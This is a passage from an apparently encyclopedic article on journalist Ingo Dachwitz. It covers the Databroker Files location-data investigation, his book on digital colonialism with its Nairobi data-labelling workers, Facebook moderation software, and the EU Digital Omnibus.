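The effects so far are mostly questions, reviews and advice. On 28 May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and other members of the US Congress asked the Pentagon how the trade endangers American soldiers. Meineck (2026), in *Die Woche, als die Databroker Files weiter Kreise zogen* ("The week the Databroker Files made more waves"), calls this a direct result of the work with Wired. That is plausible, since netzpolitik.org reported within days of the first articles in 2024 that a US senator was taking the matter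 to the Pentagon. But members of Congress were still asking questions almost two years later.

In Germany, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's police said they would stop using commercial data, and the state's data protection commissioner opened a review. None of the 16 state data protection authorities that the reporters asked could name a specific legal basis for police use of advertising data. Meineck (2026) reported in *Opposition fordert Aufklärung in acht Bundesländern* ("Opposition demands answers in eight states") that the opposition in at least eight states had demanded information and that the German Journalists' Association had called on the police not to use brokers' location data at all. When a Green member of Bavaria's parliament asked about purchases there, the state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung) classified its answer.

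The trade continues. The newest Belgian data came from July 2025, a year after the first articles, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*. Companies in the business say phone users have agreed to it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is valid only if people know who will receive their data and why. Nobody who taps "agree" in a weather app can know this if brokers resell the data several times. Germany's federal data protection commissioner and other experts therefore consider the trade unlawful.

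Enforcement is difficult because authorities mostly act on complaints, and people cannot complain about companies they have never heard of. Datastream Group is in the United States and did not answer the reporters' questions. Datarade did not answer them either, but it had told BNR that it was only an intermediary and allowed only legal offers. After a preliminary review, Berlin's data protection authority thought the regulation probably does not apply to Datarade, because the company does not process the data itself.

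The reporters and many of the experts they quote want the EU to ban tracking and profiling for advertising, which would cut off the supply of data. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, prefers a register of brokers and a narrower ban on trading particularly sensitive location data. The Commission told the team that national authorities should enforce the existing law. Two weeks later it announced that it would also examine whether further safeguards were necessary. The team's findings have not yet led to a new law.

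### Prizes

The series page, *Databroker Files* (2024), lists the Grimme Online Award 2024, a German prize for online journalism, and the Datenschutz Medienpreis 2024, a prize for media work on data protection. According to netzpolitik.org's report, *„Großartiges Investigativstück mit hoher gesellschaftlicher Relevanz“* (2026) ("Great investigative piece of high social relevance"), Dachwitz and Meineck received the German Journalist Prize for the investigation on 24 September 2026, and the jury called it a showpiece of data-driven journalism. Dachwitz has also won the Alternative Media Award, which the series page does not mention.

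The series page and the University of Bonn's biography of Dachwitz both list the European Press Prize among the awards, but the prize's own site lists a shortlisting in 2025. Winners come from the shortlist, so a win is possible, but without confirmation from the organisers it is safer to call it a nomination.

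## Digital colonialism, AI and European regulation

In February 2025, C.H. Beck published *Digitaler Kolonialismus* ("Digital colonialism"), which Dachwitz wrote with Sven Hilbig. Dachwitz's data investigations had mostly dealt with risks to Europeans, but the book is about how technology that mainly benefits richer countries harms people in poorer ones.

Hilbig is a lawyer who worked for a human rights organisation in Brazil from 2001 to 2006, according to *Big Tech und drumherum* (2025), an issue of the German computing and society magazine FIfF-Kommunikation that reprinted part of the book. According to the German Non-Fiction Prize's page, he is one of the few people in Germany involved in the World Trade Organization's talks on online commerce. He works with partner organisations in the countries concerned through Bread for the World. Dachwitz brought years of reporting on platforms and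 the data industry to the book. The March 2026 edition has the same ISBN and page count as the 2025 one, so it is probably a reprint.

### What the authors mean by colonialism

European states controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. Most of their colonies later became independent, but Dachwitz and Hilbig argue that the economic order survived. They take this idea from Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who wrote about "neo-colonialism" in 1966. He argued that the new African states were formally sovereign but had little freedom to act. Their economies still exported raw materials and imported manufactured goods, and foreign powers kept intervening.

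According to the authors, digital colonialism both depends on this order and reinforces it. Technology companies find cheap labour, minerals and weak governments in the poorer, less powerful countries of the Global South, many of them former colonies. The companies and the governments that support them then use their profits and power to preserve these conditions.

Dachwitz and Hilbig reject a purely metaphorical use of the word "colonial" because they think it hides the material differences between North and South. Some writers call the collection of personal data colonial wherever it happens, which would make a phone user in Munich as colonised as one in Nairobi.

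They credit the concept to researchers and activists from the Global South, including the Guatemalan human rights lawyer Renata Ávila Pinto, who wrote the afterword. Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry put forward a related thesis, "data colonialism". *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (Arun, 2025) reviews their book *Data Grab*.

### Two workers in Nairobi

The first chapter begins outside an office building in Nairobi, where the American outsourcing company Sama employed people to prepare data for AI systems and moderate social media. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have been its customers.

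Machine-learning systems find patterns in examples that people often have to label first. One former Sama worker, whom the authors call William, began by marking road signs, trees and vehicles in pictures for self-driving cars. He later led a team that labelled texts for OpenAI so that ChatGPT would learn what not to write. His team read mostly sexual material, including detailed descriptions of child abuse, and another team read about torture and executions. William calls the pay "peanuts" and uses the term "digital colonialism" himself.

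Nathan Nkunzimana, who uses his real name, moderated Facebook and Instagram at Sama for two years. He had lost his job in the pandemic and gone home to Burundi. When he saw the advertisement, he bought a plane ticket back to Nairobi. Nobody explained what the work involved when he applied, and it was still unclear to him during four weeks of training. He signed a confidentiality agreement that prevented him from telling even his wife about it. When he joined the moderators who handled live cases, he heard colleagues screaming and saw them cry. He spent much of his time watching pornography and sexual violence, and says he lost his faith in humanity for a while.

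To show that such work is widespread, the authors cite researchers who found people at every stage of AI production. Workers prepare the training data, correct the output and sometimes do by hand what a company sells as automation. In Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, for example, cameras and sensors were supposed to register purchases without a till. The American news site The Information reported that Amazon had wanted people to check 5 per cent of purchases, but in 2022 they had to check 70 per cent. More than 1,000 workers at an outsourcing company in India did the checking. When netzpolitik.org asked, Amazon did not dispute the figures but said it was dropping the system because customers wanted to see their receipts.

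The two personal accounts are detailed and give good evidence of what Sama's workers went through. They cannot show how typical those experiences are of data work in general, much of which is tedious rather than traumatic.

### Data, minerals, satellites and great powers

The later chapters apply the same argument to other parts of the industry. On data, the authors start from market shares. *Der koloniale Bumerang im digitalen Kolonialismus*, a student paper by Burghard that cites the book page by page, reports that Google and Apple supply the operating systems of 99 per cent of mobile devices and that Google and Microsoft handle 91 per cent of web searches. Companies collect data everywhere, store it in rich countries and have workers in poor ones prepare it, but keep the profits. The EU can at least try to restrain these companies by law, while many poorer states lack the institutions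 and economic weight to do so.

The authors also put Africa's losses from tax avoidance at an estimated 88.6 billion dollars in 2022. That sum almost certainly covers all industries, so it is weak evidence about technology companies.

The chapter on raw materials covers cobalt from the Democratic Republic of Congo and lithium from South America. Goethe-Institut's *Is Digital Better?*, a review of the book, summarises the complaint that local people live with the social and environmental damage while others make the large profits. This is the closest match to Nkrumah's description, because the countries still export the raw material and the more valuable processing happens elsewhere. Another chapter covers companies that sell surveillance technology to authoritarian governments, and hate campaigns on social media that led to violence in Ethiopia and Myanmar.

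The authors examine Elon Musk's promise that his satellite network Starlink will connect people without internet access. They cite an estimate by the South African expert Steve Song that building and launching the planned 12,000 satellites would cost about 19 billion dollars. Each satellite lasts about five years, so Starlink would have to replace 2,400 a year, at a cost of 3.9 billion dollars. In Paraguay, the equipment costs 500 dollars and the service 52 dollars a month, about twice as much as ground-based broadband. Starlink had told investors it would have 20 million paying users in 2022, but it had only three million in May 2024.

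These figures are too old to be a good guide to Starlink's current finances, but they support the argument that the service was too expensive for most people without internet access. They fit the colonial thesis less well, because a company that cannot sell to the poor is not making much money from them. The authors' better argument is about dependence. They recount how Musk refused to switch on Starlink for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's Black Sea fleet. But Ukraine is not usually counted as part of the Global South, so this example is about the power of one supplier.

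The last two chapters are about governments. China, which European powers partly colonised in the nineteenth century, now dominates the market for raw materials, exports surveillance products and finances infrastructure that leaves other countries in its debt. The EU promises a fairer "third way" between American and Chinese technology policy. Dachwitz and Hilbig think the EU's search for minerals and its high-tech border controls contradict that promise, and they count Europe among the digital colonial powers.

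### Does the comparison explain anything?

Colonialism meant conquest, foreign rule and slavery, whereas Nkunzimana applied for a job. The authors can answer this objection with Nkrumah's argument that formal freedom is worth less when there are few alternatives. Nkunzimana also agreed to work that nobody had properly described to him. But low pay and trauma are bad enough without a comparison to slavery, and the authors weaken their case when they write that the new colonial masters employ armies of low-paid workers "instead of slaves".

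Colonial history helps to explain where the work goes. Sama employs people in Kenya, Uganda, India and Costa Rica. Three of the four are former British colonies where many people speak English, which is useful to an American outsourcing company. Low wages alone would not explain the choice of these countries.

Still, Dachwitz's reporting shows that the same kind of work exists in Germany. *Warum Künstliche Intelligenz Facebooks Moderationsprobleme nicht lösen kann, ohne neue zu schaffen* ("Why artificial intelligence cannot solve Facebook's moderation problems without creating new ones"; Dachwitz and Reuter, 2019) describes a centre in Essen where a contractor's staff moderated posts for Facebook and also had to sign secrecy agreements. So outsourcing and secrecy are general practices in the industry, and the colonial comparison can at most explain why workers in Nairobi are less able to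 resist them.

The term "digital colonialism" is most useful for explaining differences between governments. "Market power" describes what Google can do to its customers and competitors, but does not explain why Brussels can fine the company while a poorer state may struggle even to tax it. A history of colonial rule is plausibly part of the reason. The term fits China less easily, because China never ruled African countries and so cannot be continuing its own colonial past there. The countries it deals with remain in a weak position, but "dependency" would describe that just as well.

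The evidence is also thinner than in some academic work on similar themes. Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism*, a book on technology in humanitarian aid, is based on more than a decade of fieldwork and desk research, York (2026) writes in *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*. Dachwitz and Hilbig rely on interviews and other people's studies, and encourage readers to consult the originals. They acknowledge that they are white Europeans who benefit from the system they criticise, and that they have hardly any room for digital success stories from the Global South. The scarcity of success stories matters more than their background, because these are the cases most likely to count against the thesis.

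### Reception and remedies

The jury of the German Non-Fiction Prize nominated the book in 2025 and praised the authors for dismantling "the myth of immaterial, neutral technology". The popular science magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft* gave it a book award the same year. The Goethe-Institut's review is sympathetic and summarises the argument more than it evaluates it. It also attributes the remark about losing faith in humanity to William, but Nkunzimana makes it in the book's first chapter.

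The authors are clearer about what is wrong than about what to do. They call for a fundamental change in business, work, trade and politics, and want Europeans to acknowledge where their prosperity depends on exploitation. The Goethe-Institut quotes them as calling the book an "analysis and indictment" and "not a guide to resistance". They do report on data workers organising for better conditions, probably the most practical remedy in the book. They leave the larger programme to Ávila Pinto, who describes ten steps towards a world without digital colonialism and imagines life in 2050.

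### Facebook's moderation software

Dachwitz had been writing about automated moderation for years before the book. The main source for the 2019 article is a moderator in Essen, whom he and Markus Reuter call Mika. Facebook's moderators had long reviewed posts that users reported. Then Facebook's software started looking for suspicious posts itself, and strange cases began to appear in a "proactive queue", many of them harmless posts containing an ambiguous word. The moderators' decisions trained the software, so old mistakes disappeared and new ones took their place. It worked better on images, and Facebook said the software had found about 96 per cent of the pictures the company removed for nudity.

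Facebook stressed that people still made the final decisions. Dachwitz and Reuter reply that automation changes public debate anyway. Under the older principle of "notice and takedown", a post stayed online until somebody complained about it. Software that searches every post ends this tolerance and struggles with jokes, quotations and satire. They also criticize the EU, which was then pushing for automatic detection of copyright violations and terrorist content.

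The article openly relies on Mika as a source. Three editors spoke to Mika for several hours, and Facebook and people at other contractors confirmed much of the account. The evidence that the software removed legitimate posts is weaker. For example, Facebook blocked a French journalist over an old picture showing the Islamic State flag, but the authors only infer that software was responsible.

In November 2020, Facebook began using machine learning to sort its moderation queue, according to Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* (2020).

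The book returns to the subject with less care. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, said in 2018 that AI would be able to solve the problem in five to ten years. Dachwitz and Hilbig declared the promise unfulfilled after seven, before the ten years were up. They also write that Meta employs more human moderators than ever, about 15,000, but Tech Brew gave roughly the same number in 2020. And they repeat almost word for word a 2019 passage about how hard it is for machines to understand context, although language models had since become much better at it. Better software could spare people like Nkunzimana the worst of the work, though they might also lose their jobs to it.

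### The Digital Omnibus

Dachwitz has published little under his own name on lobbying over the AI Act, the EU's law regulating artificial intelligence. The closest is *Zwischen DSGVO und Uploadfiltern* ("Between the GDPR and upload filters"), a 2019 review of five years of EU digital policy by Fanta, Dachwitz and colleagues. It appeared before the Commission proposed the Act, but links to a netzpolitik.org report on how industry softened a set of ethics guidelines for AI.

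He has written much more directly about the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission presented on 19 November 2025. netzpolitik.org had already published the drafts, and the Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch credited it as the source. On the day of the presentation, Dachwitz published a commentary, "Auf Crash-Kurs mit digitalen Grundrechten" ("On a collision course with digital fundamental rights"). The next day, he and Leisegang published a more sober list of questions and answers. FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted both.

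In the commentary, he accuses the Commission of sacrificing data protection to the "AI hype" and helping American companies more than European ones. He says the proposal would give AI companies a kind of free pass to train their systems on personal data. They could rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent, as long as people could object. The change looks less dramatic in the questions and answers, because the European Data Protection Board had already opened the way to such training and a Cologne court had refused to stop Meta from doing it. The Commission mostly wanted to write an existing interpretation into law.

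His more serious objection concerns pseudonymised data, which carry an ID instead of a name. The Commission wanted to stop treating them as personal data for companies that are unlikely to be able to identify the people concerned, and cited a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court. Dachwitz and Leisegang point to the traded location data, which labelled people only with advertising IDs but still led reporters to senior EU officials. This shows that pseudonyms can offer little protection, but not that data brokers would escape the law, since a broker that can easily identify people should not qualify for the exception. The real danger is in enforcement, where the privacy organisation noyb warned of endless disputes over what each company could and would do with its data.

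Dachwitz defends the existing law but criticises parts of it. He writes that the General Data Protection Regulation burdens small firms and clubs while large companies with many lawyers get around it, and he welcomes plans to merge four data laws and simplify the reporting of security incidents. But some of his polemic is careless. He says the Commission imposes the fines that large companies shrug off, but national authorities enforce the regulation. He also claims that many Europeans would probably prefer less AI in their lives, but the survey he links to is about Meta's use of personal data. His comparison of the Commission's language with that of Trump and Putin adds nothing to the argument.

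Other critics share many of his concerns. An open letter published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2025), the association to which Dachwitz belongs, cites netzpolitik.org's location-data findings to argue against the package. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, also attributes the Commission's change of course to a fear of missing out on AI. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission proposed substantive changes without fully assessing their effects and relied on one-sided estimates of the savings.

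The Commission argued that simpler rules would leave companies more time and money for innovation. It wanted to cut administrative burdens by 25 per cent overall, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025). Its best argument for delaying parts of the AI Act was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. A commentary published by Chambers, a legal information company, adds that early regulation had made Europe less attractive for AI investment and caused trade friction with the United States.

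DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, called the package a step in the right direction but considered the data protection regulation still unsuitable for small and medium-sized firms. Dachwitz and DIHK therefore agree that small firms have a problem, but disagree about whether the package would solve it by weakening the law for everyone. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a paper by the German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, says the package would bring such firms no relief at all.

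The Commission had split the package into two proposals, and the one on AI moved quickly. *Digital Omnibus package* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warned in February that without a swift agreement many duties for high-risk AI systems would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment postponed the duties for systems used in areas such as employment and migration control to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, not the December 2028 date that Dachwitz and Leisegang had given.

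So the delay he criticised became law. But the same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, so it was not purely deregulation. It left the data protection changes, his main concern, to the other proposal.

### The AI risks he writes about

Dachwitz writes about harms that AI companies and governments already cause, or that he expects from weaker laws: exploited workers, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few corporations. In his commentary on the omnibus, he calls those who benefit from it "surveillance capitalists and AI robber barons".

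Dachwitz does not appear to have taken a public position on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The closest passage is in the book's first chapter, where he and Hilbig write that technology bosses seem to disagree only about whether thinking machines will be a beautiful dream or a nightmare of superintelligent robots. They then turn to William, who wants to know when he will receive fair pay and who will answer for what happened to him. In a footnote, they call autonomous AI a "myth" that helps developers, sellers and users hide their responsibility.

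They also describe language models as "stochastic parrots", which produce plausible sentences without processing their meaning. This description is now a poor guide to what such systems can do. The point about responsibility does not depend on the description, but it also does not settle the question of control, since a company can be fully responsible for a system it cannot fully control.
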